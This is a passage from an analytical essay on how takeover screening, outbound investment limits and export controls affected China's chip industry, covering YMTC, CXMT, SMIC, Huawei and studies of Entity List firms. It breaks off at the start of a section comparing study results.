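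When Midea took over KUKA in January 2017, it gained one of the world's leading robot companies without having to develop an industrial robot itself. It is harder to show that other Chinese companies benefited. Chinese brands held more than half of China's robot market by 2024, up from less than a third a decade earlier, but much of the growth came from companies such as Estun and Inovance, which had no part in the deal. These companies might have hired people who had worked for KUKA in China, but they could have done that if KUKA had stayed under German ownership.

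### Micron was out of reach

The most useful case is Tsinghua Unigroup's $23 billion offer in July 2015 for Micron, a large American maker of memory chips. Tsinghua Unigroup was an investment company with ties to the Chinese state. Micron replied that the US authorities would block the deal, according to the South China Morning Post's *Micron believes deal with China's Tsinghua not possible*. The offer went no further, and CFIUS never decided the case.

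Unigroup then agreed to pay almost $4 billion for 15% of Western Digital, an American disk-drive manufacturer, and one board seat. AVCJ, a publication on Asian private equity, reported that CFIUS hesitated over whether it had the power to review so small a stake. Unigroup dropped the deal in February 2016, when CFIUS decided to investigate. The 2018 law would have removed most of the doubt about CFIUS's authority.

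China had good reason to want to make memory chips. The two main kinds are DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and NAND flash, which stores files and keeps them without power. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, made nearly all the world's DRAM. None of them was going to sell itself to a Chinese company, and Chinese manufacturers had little experience making memory chips. Over the next few years, two Chinese companies entered the business by different routes.

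### YMTC and flash memory

Flash makers had been running out of ways to shrink memory cells on a flat chip, and between 2013 and 2016 they switched to stacking the cells in layers. Stacking depends less on printing the smallest possible features and more on etching deep, uniform holes through the stack. This made much of the leaders' experience with flat chips less useful, so it was a convenient time for a newcomer to enter the market.

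China's stacked-flash project was older than Unigroup's offer for Micron. The milestones on the website of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) begin with research in 2014 and a nine-layer test chip in 2015, both at XMC, a state-backed factory in Wuhan that was working with the American flash company Spansion. Being refused Micron probably led Unigroup to put more money into the project. I-Connect007's *Tsinghua Unigroup Acquires Majority Stake in XMC* describes how Unigroup took control of XMC. In July 2016, XMC's flash business became part of the newly formed YMTC.

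The analysts quoted in that article suggested that Micron might still supply technology for a plant that Unigroup paid for, a kind of arrangement Micron already had in Taiwan. That didn't happen, and YMTC had to hire people instead. Its chief executive, Simon Yang, had managed research and manufacturing at Intel and been chief operating officer of SMIC, according to a biography from the trade association SEMI. In 2015 Unigroup also recruited Charles Kau, who had run Nanya, Taiwan's biggest DRAM maker. The Taipei Times (2020) called Kau the first top executive from a Taiwanese memory company to join a Chinese firm backed by Beijing. Kau's expertise was mainly in DRAM, and Unigroup's DRAM plans came to nothing.

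YMTC began mass-producing its first chip, which had 32 layers, in 2018 and its second, which had 64, in 2019. It built the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then bonded the wafers together, which takes less space than putting the cells and circuits side by side. James and Choe of TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, compared how much data different chips store per square millimetre. YMTC's 64-layer chip stored 4.41 gigabits, almost exactly the same as the equivalent from Micron and Intel and nearly 30% more than Samsung's. These figures came partly from YMTC's own description of its product, so the later teardowns are better evidence.

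In 2020, when YMTC's 64-layer chip was in full production, the leading manufacturers had passed 90 layers. TechInsights put the company about one generation behind. YMTC mass-produced a 128-layer chip in 2021, then skipped the 176-layer generation and moved to 232 layers. In November 2022 TechInsights found the 232-layer chip in a retail drive. Its report *YMTC's Xtacking 3.0, first to 200+ layers* (2022) says that no other company's chip with more than 200 layers had yet been found on the market. Micron was just starting to ship its own, so YMTC led by only weeks or months. Still, it had caught up with the leading manufacturers six years after its founding and eight years after the research began.

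The Chinese memory maker YMTC relied on imported equipment. Until October 2022, Chinese memory factories could buy nearly all the equipment they wanted from American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. The US government therefore kept Chinese buyers from acquiring a chip company while letting the same buyers purchase chipmaking machines. TechInsights expected the new equipment controls to slow YMTC significantly.

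YMTC nevertheless released its next generation in 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 it was third in the world by volume of flash shipped, ahead of Japan's Kioxia. The research firm Counterpoint put its share at 14%, according to Hwang (2026) in the South Korean outlet inews24. Chen (2026), in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, gives 16.5%. The company's profits are weaker evidence of its technology, because a worldwide shortage caused by AI data centres raised the price of all memory. YMTC's average selling price in the first quarter of 2026 was 173% above its average for 2025.

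A better sign is that technology now flows in both directions. Chen cites Korean press reports that Samsung has licensed YMTC's wafer-bonding patents.

### CXMT and DRAM

Zhu Yiming, an engineer who had worked in Silicon Valley, founded ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) with the city government of Hefei in 2016. The company had no connection with Unigroup. DRAM makers were keeping the same basic chip design, so CXMT had to learn what its competitors had spent decades working out.

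CXMT, a Chinese DRAM maker, drew on technology from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in January 2009. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes this in detail. Infineon, Qimonda's former parent, sold some 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and applications to a Canadian patent company in 2015 for about €30 million. CXMT's managers have said they obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. They also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had worked for Qimonda and its parent companies for 24 years and could explain which of its designs were worth keeping. Qimonda was no longer a company that could be bought, so there was no takeover for a government to approve.

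The patents can't have taught CXMT how to make its first chips. WiLAN (2019), their Canadian owner, announced the licence on 5 December 2019. Three days earlier, *ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is Ramping up Chinese DRAM Using Qimonda IP* (Shilov, 2019) had reported that CXMT was already producing 19-nanometre DRAM, about a year behind its plan. Qimonda's most advanced cell was also a 46-nanometre design, several generations older than what CXMT was making. The licence mostly gave CXMT some protection against lawsuits.

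South Korean prosecutors instead attribute the jump to CXMT's use of Samsung's process. Samsung had spent five years and about 1.6 trillion won on its 18-nanometre DRAM. Jeon, a former Samsung engineer whom a court had sentenced to seven years in prison in April 2026, testified that CXMT had no basic laboratories when it started and wanted Samsung's process plan from the beginning. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) describes the plan as a list of roughly 600 manufacturing steps with temperatures and pressures for each. VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* reports the prosecutors' claim that CXMT's documents matched Samsung's by 98.2%.

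That percentage depends on which documents the prosecutors compared. But Chae (2026), writing for the South Korean site Wikitree, reports that a former Samsung manager appealing a long sentence told the court in September 2026 that CXMT's process had been Samsung's. A defendant making an appeal has a reason to show remorse, but no obvious reason to make this up. The timing also fits, because CXMT, a new company with no laboratories, was making 19-nanometre chips within about three and a half years, while Samsung, the most experienced manufacturer in the world, had needed five years for a similar process. CXMT probably got its basic cell design from Qimonda's documents and engineers, and learned from Samsung's recipe how to manufacture at a much smaller size.

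CXMT also needed investors willing to lose money for a long time. Hefei's investment companies put up 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase. Even after its first annual profit, in 2025, CXMT had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan, or about $5 billion. That is a little over a fifth of what Unigroup had offered for Micron, but it excludes most of the money tied up in factories.

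CXMT is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. TechNode's *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2* (2026) puts its share of global DRAM revenue at 10% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier, and Chen puts it at 9% in the third. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT will have nearly as much factory capacity as Micron by the end of the year, but that its current main product costs over 30% more per bit to make than its competitors' products. As with YMTC, the shortage hides this cost disadvantage. In the first quarter, CXMT's prices rose by about 57%, while its memory shipments rose by only 11%.

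CXMT's technology is still well behind. In autumn 2026 the company announced mass production with its fifth-generation process, which Wang and colleagues treat as equivalent to one that Micron began shipping more than five years earlier, in January 2021. Other estimates of the lag are shorter, such as the three years that TechPowerUp reported in early 2025, but their sources don't say what they measured. The lag is longer in the stacked memory that AI processors use.

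### How much did losing Micron cost China?

Suppose that CFIUS had approved the takeover, Unigroup had completed it in 2016, and it had then spent two years building a Chinese factory around Micron's processes. Up-to-date memory chips would have come off Chinese production lines in about 2018. In reality China caught up in flash at the end of 2022 and hasn't yet done so in DRAM:

flash: 2022 − 2018 = 4 years

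DRAM: more than 2026 − 2018 = 8 years

These are upper limits, because Micron would still have needed export licences to send its American know-how to China, CFIUS would have attached conditions, and many of the engineers might have left. East Germany's trouble with Toshiba's process shows that help from a willing company isn't always enough, although Chinese factories in 2016 were far better than East German ones in 1985. The DRAM figure also includes the effect of the equipment controls since 2022. A fair guess might be a delay of one to three years in flash and perhaps five in DRAM, though both estimates are very uncertain.

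There's also a case that the refusal helped China. A Chinese owner of Micron would have had less reason to fund a different way of building flash chips, and YMTC's design is now good enough for competitors to license. Soviet engineers who copied IBM never produced a design that good. The argument is much stronger for flash than for DRAM, where CXMT seems to have copied a competitor anyway.

Buyers whose deals were approved owned the technology at closing, though moving it could take years, and Magnequench's owners needed almost a decade. Blocked buyers had to find a replacement, and how long that took depended on what else was for sale. Canyon Bridge found another chip designer in nine days, and CATIC got machine tools in under five years. The delay looks longest for DRAM, where nobody would sell a working company at any price. Foreign availability therefore seems to matter for companies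 just as it does for machines, although a determined buyer can also hire away the staff of a company it can't buy.

This comparison is only suggestive. Governments block the deals that worry them most, so the blocked buyers probably had more to gain than the approved ones. The cases also come from different decades and industries, and nearly all the delays are guesses, because they depend on a date that nobody observed.

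Economists who study investment screening have mostly measured its effects on the country doing the screening, namely whether stricter laws reduce foreign takeovers or lower the value of the companies that foreigners might have bought. No one seems to have tracked what buyers received through takeovers and how productive they became, as Glitz and Meyersson did for the Stasi's spying. Such a study would need to compare approved deals with those that companies withdrew under pressure, and US law keeps CFIUS's files on both confidential.

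## Limits on investing in a rival: Taiwan from 1996, the United States from 2023

Blocking takeovers doesn't stop a country's own investors from funding companies or building factories in the rival's territory, so some governments also screen outbound investment. China has plenty of money of its own, so screening investment there may seem pointless.

President Biden's order of August 2023, which started the American programme, relied on a different argument. According to the US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the order was partly about the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment. An experienced investor may join the board, find managers, introduce customers and reassure other investors. A state bank can lend a start-up the same amount but usually can't provide this help.

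The case against limiting investment is that a rival can replace foreign investors and their money. Morris Chang founded TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it makes chips that other companies design. Five years after Taiwan began restricting investment in China, Chang told the Taipei Times (2001) that if no foreign company went there, the Chinese "could always do it themselves", because low-end expertise is easy to pick up. Chang wanted to build plants in China, so this belief suited his interests, and his argument did not address whether high-end expertise is just as easy to get.

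### "No haste, be patient"

President Lee Teng-hui adopted the "no haste, be patient" policy in 1996, which capped investments in China at US$50 million and banned Taiwanese companies from building chip plants there. Slowing China was at most one of several aims. Chen Po-chih, who defended the principle after meeting the president-elect in May 2000, told the Taipei Times (2000) that the goal was to keep most of Taiwan's resources and talent at home. The government also worried about losing jobs and having its technology stolen.

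Hundreds of smaller companies got around the spending limit by registering their Chinese ventures in places such as the Cayman Islands. Large companies in strategic industries found this harder and lobbied against the policy instead. Lee's successor, Chen Shui-bian, replaced it in 2001 with what Taiwan's Presidential Office called "active opening and effective management".

The ban on chip plants lasted until 2002. Tkacik (2002), in *Strategic Risks in U.S. and Taiwan Advanced Technology Investments in China*, describes the terms that the government announced that March. Taiwanese companies could move three plants to China by 2005, using old equipment and making chips with features of 0.25 microns or larger. The plants had to use 8-inch wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory prints many chips at once. The newest plants used 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area and so produce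 chips more cheaply:

(12 ÷ 8)² = 2.25

The detailed rules followed in August. TIPLO's *Application for Setting Up Wafer Fab in Mainland China Open* (2002), a note from a Taiwanese law firm, reports that the applicant had to keep control of the Chinese plant and own any resulting patents. The applicant also needed a 12-inch plant already in mass production in Taiwan, for at least six months according to Semiconductor Digest (2002). Only TSMC and its main Taiwanese competitor, UMC, had 12-inch plants at the time. This condition kept each company's best factory at home and ensured that the Chinese plant would be a generation of equipment behind.

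The chipmakers objected that China could already get 8-inch technology elsewhere. They had a point, since the Taipei Times (2002) counted four 8-inch plants in China. But if the technology was widely available, letting TSMC bring it to China would not have given China much. TSMC received the first approval in February 2003 and was still the only company with one at the end of 2005.

### How SMIC got started anyway

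Richard Chang was born in Nanjing, grew up in Taiwan and became a US citizen. He spent 20 years at Texas Instruments, where he helped build and run ten chip factories, and then headed a Taiwanese chipmaker that TSMC bought in 2000. In April of that year he founded SMIC, which became China's leading chipmaker. He registered it in the Cayman Islands and built its first factories in Shanghai.

SMIC's *Amendment No. 6 to the Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2004), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, shows what its investors brought besides money. The directors included an executive from Goldman Sachs and founders or co-founders of the venture capital firms H&Q Asia Pacific, New Enterprise Associates and Walden International. Another director had worked at Toshiba for decades. SMIC had 122 employees at the end of 2000 and 4,443 three years later, and its customers included Texas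 Instruments, Samsung and Broadcom. The prospectus doesn't show which of these customers or employees came through an investor, so it is hard to say how much the investors' contacts helped.

SMIC had Chinese as well as foreign backing. Tkacik called it mostly a Chinese government operation, which seems too strong given its directors. But the board also included the chief executive of Shanghai Industrial, whose chairman was a former city official. Richard Chang said the authorities told him how much he could borrow and from which Chinese banks. SMIC planned to spend about $3.3 billion on factories and equipment in 2004 and 2005, and expected its share sale to foreign investors to raise $970 million, less than a third of that amount.

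Grace, a second Shanghai chipmaker, is a rough test of whether money was enough. Winston Wong, the son of a Taiwanese industrialist, founded it in 2000 with a son of China's president. Chinese banks reportedly lent it $1.1 billion of the $1.65 billion it needed for its first phase. Grace had money and strong political connections, but SMIC became the industry leader. SMIC probably led because of its experienced managers and engineers more than its American shareholders. However, this comparison covers only two companies, and SMIC also received land and tax exemptions from the Chinese government.

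Morris Chang also thought the engineers mattered. He said in 2001 that he had expected the new Chinese ventures to struggle, "but then our engineers started going over to them."

Taiwan did not punish SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, until March 2005, when the economics ministry fined him NT$5 million (about US$159,000) for investing without permission. The fine was about one six-thousandth of what SMIC had expected to raise from its share sale. The ministry told him to give up his stake within six months or be fined again. A Nomura analyst told the Taipei Times (2005) that the penalty would be hard to enforce against an American citizen and was meant as a warning to others. Chang later won a lawsuit over the fine, according to Sung and Lam's *SMIC Chang won in China investment fine settlement*.

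### The UMC–HeJian case

Taiwan could act more easily against UMC, the world's second-largest contract chipmaker, because it was a Taiwanese company with Taiwanese executives. In February 2005 prosecutors began investigating its links with HeJian, a start-up chipmaker in the Chinese city of Suzhou. In January 2006 they charged UMC's chairman, Robert Tsao, and vice-chairman, John Hsuan, who both resigned.

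The indictment alleged that the two had invested in HeJian to get around the restrictions, without the approval of UMC's board. According to the Taipei Times, prosecutors said they had lists of orders UMC had passed to HeJian and evidence that UMC had handed over core technology. If the prosecutors were right, HeJian got customers and know-how from UMC, and governments worry more about that kind of help than about money.

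But the charges were breach of trust and false accounting, so the trial was about the executives' duties to shareholders, not whether China had gained technology. Prosecutors asked for two years in prison for Tsao and 22 months for Hsuan. The courts acquitted both men, and after the Supreme Court ordered a retrial, the High Court acquitted them again in 2010. Fudzilla's *UMC bosses not guilt of illegal investment* gives the reason as a lack of evidence that UMC had lost money. Any benefit to UMC from HeJian therefore made it harder to convict anyone of harming UMC's shareholders. Prosecutors dropped the case that October, according to Cheng and Shen's *Taiwan prosecutors drop case against ex-UMC execs*.

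Both men still lost their posts and went through more than four years of court proceedings. This may have discouraged other executives from investing, though investments that were never made can't be counted. *Controlling the Uncontrollable* (Chu 2008) used interviews to study how Taiwanese chip companies broke the rules and, as its title suggests, found the rules hard to enforce.

### What Taiwan delayed

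The limits clearly delayed Taiwanese companies' own plants in China. For TSMC's first plant, the delay was probably two years at most. Morris Chang had thought until about 2001 that China wasn't ready for advanced chipmaking, so TSMC was unlikely to build there much before then, and it had approval by early 2003.

The delay was longer for 12-inch plants. SMIC became the first Chinese company to produce 12-inch wafers in September 2004. Taiwan kept its own companies from running such plants in China for another decade. TSMC (2015) applied to build one in Nanjing in December 2015, and the government approved it two months later. Production was due to start in the second half of 2018:

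2018 − 2004 = 14 years

This is an upper limit, because TSMC had its own reasons to keep its best factories in Taiwan. It had accused SMIC of stealing its trade secrets, and a plant in China would have trained more engineers for SMIC to hire.

Taiwan has since tightened its rules again. TechSpot describes an "N-1" rule under which chipmakers' plants abroad must be at least one generation behind those in Taiwan. The rule may make little difference in China for now, because TSMC's Nanjing plant was four generations behind the leading edge in 2023, according to the Taipei Times.

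Any delay to Chinese companies is much harder to find. By early 2004 SMIC was offering 0.13-micron production, while Taiwan still limited TSMC's Chinese plant to 0.25 microns, two generations older. The limits may even have helped SMIC. Its prospectus told investors that TSMC and UMC both wanted plants in China, that Taiwan could lift its restrictions at any time, and that the added competition could hurt SMIC's business. Prospectuses also list unlikely risks, but this one was real because TSMC had more money, more experience and better customer relations, and Taiwan's government was keeping it out of SMIC's home market.

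On the other hand, open investment would have given Chinese engineers a chance to learn inside TSMC's and UMC's plants, as others did in the joint ventures of the 1990s. No one has measured either effect, so it is unclear whether China gained or lost overall.

Investment limits also did little to stop people from moving to mainland chipmakers. The ministry fined Richard Chang for putting money into SMIC, but the limits did not cover engineers who only took jobs there. TSMC had to go to court itself, and in January 2002 it won a provisional order against improper recruitment by SMIC's Shanghai subsidiary, though TSMC said the order had no force outside Taiwan. In January 2005 SMIC agreed to pay TSMC $175 million over six years to settle their disputes over patents and trade secrets. The settlement was over a thousand times the government's fine, but SMIC had already built its factories. The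 South China Morning Post later put the number of Taiwanese engineers in the mainland chip industry in the tens of thousands. One of them said his salary had tripled in two years.

### The American rules

The American programme covers more technologies than Taiwan's ban on chip plants but leaves many investments unrestricted. Biden's order covered semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. The Treasury's rules, published in November 2024, took effect on 2 January 2025. They apply to American investors' deals with companies linked to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Investors may not fund the most sensitive work, and must notify the Treasury of deals involving some less sensitive chips and AI systems.

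In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The act adds Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba to the list of countries and extends the programme to fields such as supercomputers and hypersonic weapons. It changed nothing immediately, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025), because the Treasury first had to write new rules.

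The Treasury proposed those rules on 22 October 2026. It is taking comments until 7 December and has to issue the final version by 13 March 2027. Until then the rules of January 2025 remain in force.

The proposal is much stricter on AI than the current rules, which depend on a system's purpose and the computing power used to train it. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the Treasury now wants to ban investment in any AI system, including software agents, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, because the technology is moving too fast for a single threshold. This would avoid the problem officials had with supercomputers, whose speed limit they had to keep raising. The proposal would also ban investment in much of biotechnology and require American executives at foreign companies to report certain deals they direct.

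Another change deals with companies that move abroad only on paper. The American venture capital firm Benchmark invested in Manus, an AI start-up that had moved its legal home from China to Singapore, and the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the deal. Taiwanese investors had used the Cayman Islands in much the same way 25 years earlier. The new definition would consider where a company does most of its business and whether Chinese citizens or organisations can direct its management.

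Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the rules would still exempt deals of up to $50,000 and many purely financial investments, including purchases of shares on the stock market. The exemption for share purchases fits the argument about intangible benefits, since someone who buys a few shares on an exchange doesn't help run the company. It also lets a Chinese company that can sell shares to the public still raise American money.

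Enforcement may be a weakness, as it was in Taiwan. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that the Treasury's budget request was for less than $10 million and seven new staff. Another weakness is that a Chinese start-up that loses an American investor can still look for a European one, although the law encourages officials to persuade allies to adopt similar programmes and the European Union began considering one in 2025. The start-up can also turn to the Chinese state, as the memory maker CXMT did when the city of Hefei paid for most of its first phase.

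### Has American investment fallen because of the rules?

American venture investment in China was already shrinking before August 2023. Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies, slower growth and worsening relations with Washington had all made Chinese start-ups less attractive. A fall in investment between 2021 and 2025 therefore doesn't show that the rules worked.

An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose that American investors put $8 billion into Chinese chip and AI companies in 2021, and that the amount halved every year, to $4 billion in 2022, $2 billion in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $0.5 billion in 2025. Investment in the first year of the rules would be 94% lower than in 2021. But it would also be exactly where the earlier trend was heading:

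effect of the rules = actual investment in 2025 − investment expected without them = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

The trend is only a guess at what would have happened without the rules. If investment would otherwise have recovered in 2025, the rules kept money out. Some investors may also have pulled back before August 2023 because they expected restrictions, in which case the policy caused part of the earlier fall.

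The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, so some American money is still going into Chinese chips and AI. But nobody had to notify the Treasury before 2025, so there is no earlier count to help judge whether investment has fallen. The figure also leaves out deals that investors abandoned and any they should have reported but didn't.

A better study would compare chips and AI with biotechnology, which the current rules don't cover. If American investment fell further in the covered fields than in biotechnology after the rules took effect, and European investment did not, the rules would be the likely reason. Researchers would still have to allow for the export controls on chips, which also make Chinese chip companies a riskier investment. To show a delay, they would need to find out whether the companies that lost American investors developed their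 products more slowly. The comparison will be harder after March 2027 if the final rule also covers biotechnology.

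## Chinese firms under US restrictions, 2007–2026

The American outbound investment rules are too new to have left much evidence, but the Entity List gives economists plenty of cases to study. According to Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa's *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026), the Commerce Department never added more than 25 Chinese companies to the list in a year before 2018, and has added about 140 a year since then.

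### Huawei

Huawei makes phones and telephone-network equipment, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs chips. The US put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), describes how Google could no longer provide its services to Huawei, which then developed its own operating system.

After the listing, Huawei could still get advanced chips because TSMC made HiSilicon's phone processors in Taiwan, and American rules mostly did not cover them. In 2020 the US government extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment or software.

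Huawei's accounts suggest that the 2020 rule hurt the company much more than the 2019 listing did. Its revenue reached a record 891 billion yuan in 2020, after more than a year on the list, then fell to 637 billion in 2021. Sales of phones and other consumer devices roughly halved. Part of that drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, but Huawei sold Honor because it couldn't get parts for those phones either. Stockpiled chips may have postponed some of the damage from the listing.

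In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made in China by SMIC, on an older process than TSMC had used for Huawei in 2020. Huawei's revenue recovered to 880.9 billion yuan in 2025, about 1% below its record, according to Reuters' *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* (2026). Revenue rose another 9.6% in the first half of 2026, so it will set a record this year if the second half matches last year's. Huawei's phone shipments in China also grew in the third quarter, while the whole market shrank by 15.4%, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026). But profit fell 36% in the first half, which Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) attributes to research spending and the rising cost of components.

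Huawei took about six years to return to its 2020 revenue. That recovery time probably understates the loss, because the company had been growing quickly and would presumably have continued to.

ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) argues that the controls failed, since American policymakers wanted to kill Huawei and it survived. Huawei's share of the world market for telecom equipment even rose slightly, from 29% in early 2018 to 31%. This is good evidence that the controls didn't destroy Huawei, but not that they did it no harm, because network equipment was the part of its business that depended least on having the newest chips.

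Huawei's research spending is also weaker evidence that the restrictions backfired than it seems. According to Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025), it rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, or about 12% a year. Between 2015 and 2018 it had grown by about 19% a year. Even so, Huawei kept increasing its research budget while its revenue fell. By 2025 it was spending 192.3 billion yuan, or 21.8% of revenue, according to Huawei (2026). That is more than five times what its Swedish competitor Ericsson spent, although Huawei also makes many products that Ericsson doesn't.

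### Comparing companies on and off the list

One company can't show what the restrictions do in general, so economists compare groups:

effect = change at companies on the list − change at similar companies off the list

Most of the percentages below are losses or gains measured against what the economists expected to happen. For example, a company's revenue might grow from 100 to 105 after it goes on the list, while revenue at similar companies grows from 100 to 150. Even though the company grew, its revenue is 30% lower than expected (105 ÷ 150 = 0.7).

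The method assumes that the two groups would have developed similarly without the restrictions. Economists make this more plausible by matching companies on size, industry or earlier patents, and by checking that the groups followed parallel trends before the restrictions. They also have to exclude companies already on the list from the comparison group. Otherwise, a newly restricted company might seem to be doing well only because it is compared with one that has been shrinking for years.

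Matching can't correct for customers who move from restricted companies to unrestricted ones. If 10 billion yuan of sales move to a Chinese rival, the gap between the two companies widens by 20 billion, even though Chinese companies' total sales haven't changed.

### Smaller companies, but how much smaller?

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found 1,227 Chinese entries on the Entity List but had enough financial data for only 149 of them. Between 2012 and 2024, being on the list reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33%, total assets by 36% and cash by about half. The effect on revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% after five years, though the five-year figure covers only companies added to the list before 2020.

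The economists suggest that restricting a company's purchases reduced its sales so much because its products got worse without American parts, customers began to see it as risky, or it couldn't fill its orders. They couldn't tell which reason mattered most. Revenue fell fastest in electronics and computing, which is consistent with missing parts being the cause.

These companies were much smaller than Huawei. Before they were listed, they averaged about 700 million yuan in revenue and about 640 employees. If the restrictions had reduced Huawei's 2024 revenue by 82%, its revenue that year without them would have been about 4.8 trillion yuan, more than five times its record.

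The paper also reports that the restrictions do not, on average, force companies out of business, but its evidence for this is weak. The sample includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after going on the list, so it excludes any that quickly went bankrupt. The economists tried to count closures but couldn't distinguish companies that had closed from those that had stopped publishing accounts. Among the survivors, the solvency ratio, a measure of financial strength, didn't change significantly.

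Hayakawa and Yang found a much smaller effect. They studied manufacturers and information technology companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, and estimated that total assets fell by about 6%. Using a second method, they found no clear fall. Their main estimate covers only the first year, when the damage is smallest. They also counted a company as restricted if another member of its business group was on the list, which probably brought in some companies that could still buy American goods. Publicly traded companies can also usually raise money more easily than others. The true effect on a typical company is probably between the two studies' estimates, and it seems to grow with time.

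### Patents and research

Cao and colleagues matched the Entity List to a worldwide patent database and found 182 restricted companies. After being listed, companies filed 9.9% fewer patents than similar companies. The drop was 14.0% when patents were weighted by how often other inventors cited them, so patent quality fell too.

The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Companies without such partners filed as many patents as before, and possibly more. Restricted companies replaced some of their American collaborators with people from Japan, South Korea and other advanced Asian economies. This is more evidence for the Bucy Report's view that contact with skilled people matters more than products. But from 2018 the US government also prosecuted suspected technology theft under its "China Initiative", which may have frightened off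 American partners whether or not a Chinese company was on the list.

Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found the opposite for patents. An early draft of the paper reports that the 46 restricted companies they studied, all listed on Chinese stock exchanges, increased both patenting and research spending. So did Chinese companies that had been importing the same goods from America, perhaps because they feared being restricted next.

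Liu, Ruan and Zheng also found that in the weeks around the news that a company was going on the list, its Chinese suppliers' shares rose by 3.48% more than expected, while its American suppliers' shares fell by 2.93%. Share prices only reflect what investors expect, but the researchers found that the Chinese suppliers' profits grew afterwards and the American suppliers' fell.

Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, summarise a 2024 paper that found a similar split. Restricted companies and the downstream companies that used their technology became less profitable and less innovative, while upstream companies became more productive and did more original research. Upstream companies here are those whose patents the restricted field builds on, so they supply ideas and not necessarily parts. Cao and colleagues used patent links in the same way and also found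 losses downstream and a modest gain upstream.

### The 2007 "military catch-all" rule

The most striking evidence that controls can encourage research comes from a rule the Commerce Department issued in June 2007, in the same regulation that created the validated end-user programme. The rule required a licence for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Many exporters couldn't tell whether a Chinese customer had military links, so they stopped selling to any customer that might have them.

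The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after companies complained, leaving 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this change as a natural experiment. It compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones, following both groups until 2013.

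Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%, while imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other countries replaced only part of the lost supply. The affected companies then spent 49.1% more on research and filed 41.3% more patents. Their patents related to the controlled products rose by 65.1% and their other patents by 41.6%, so they weren't only trying to replace what they had lost.

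This design is better than that of most Entity List studies because both groups of products were on the draft list. But officials didn't choose the 18 products at random, since they kept those with more military importance and considered whether China could buy them elsewhere. The Chinese government, which had launched a long-term plan for "indigenous innovation" in 2006, may have wanted to develop the same products anyway. Of the headline results, the rise in research spending is no longer statistically significant when the economists match companies more closely, and the rise in total patents isn't significant under another method. The rise in patents related to the controlled products remains significant in both checks and is probably the most reliable result.

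Chinese suppliers of the controlled products seem to have responded even more strongly. Their related patents rose by 361%, though this was an increase of only about 0.07 patents per company per year from a base of about 0.02. The records of who supplied whom begin only in 2014. A company that had successfully developed a replacement after 2007 was more likely to be a supplier by then, so this method may over-represent successful companies.

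### China's rare-earth restrictions in 2010

China has also used export controls, and the response abroad was similar. Rare earths are 17 metals used, usually in tiny amounts, in magnets, batteries, lamps and catalysts. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. In September, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, China reportedly stopped shipments to Japan. World prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level. China lifted the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

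In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) found that after the restrictions, companies outside China filed many more patents on ways to use less of the rare earths or do without them. Toyota, Honda, Hitachi and Philips all announced such efforts. Industries that depended heavily on rare earths then increased their exports faster than other industries in the same country. From 2010 to 2018, export growth was 0.35 percentage points a year higher for each standard deviation of extra dependence. That adds up to nearly 3% over eight years, a modest gain when the restrictions would be expected to cause a loss.

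Users of rare earths learned to use less of them, but other countries built little alternative supply. The main American mine reopened and soon closed again when its owner went bankrupt. China still does about 90% of the processing, and in April 2025 it imposed new restrictions on six rare earths and the magnets that contain them.

The case is only a rough guide to American controls on China. The companies that used rare earths were some of the world's best engineering companies, and they could still buy the materials if they paid enough. A Chinese company that loses access to an advanced chip may have less expertise and no legal supplier.

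### Why the studies disagree

The main results for Chinese companies look contradictory:

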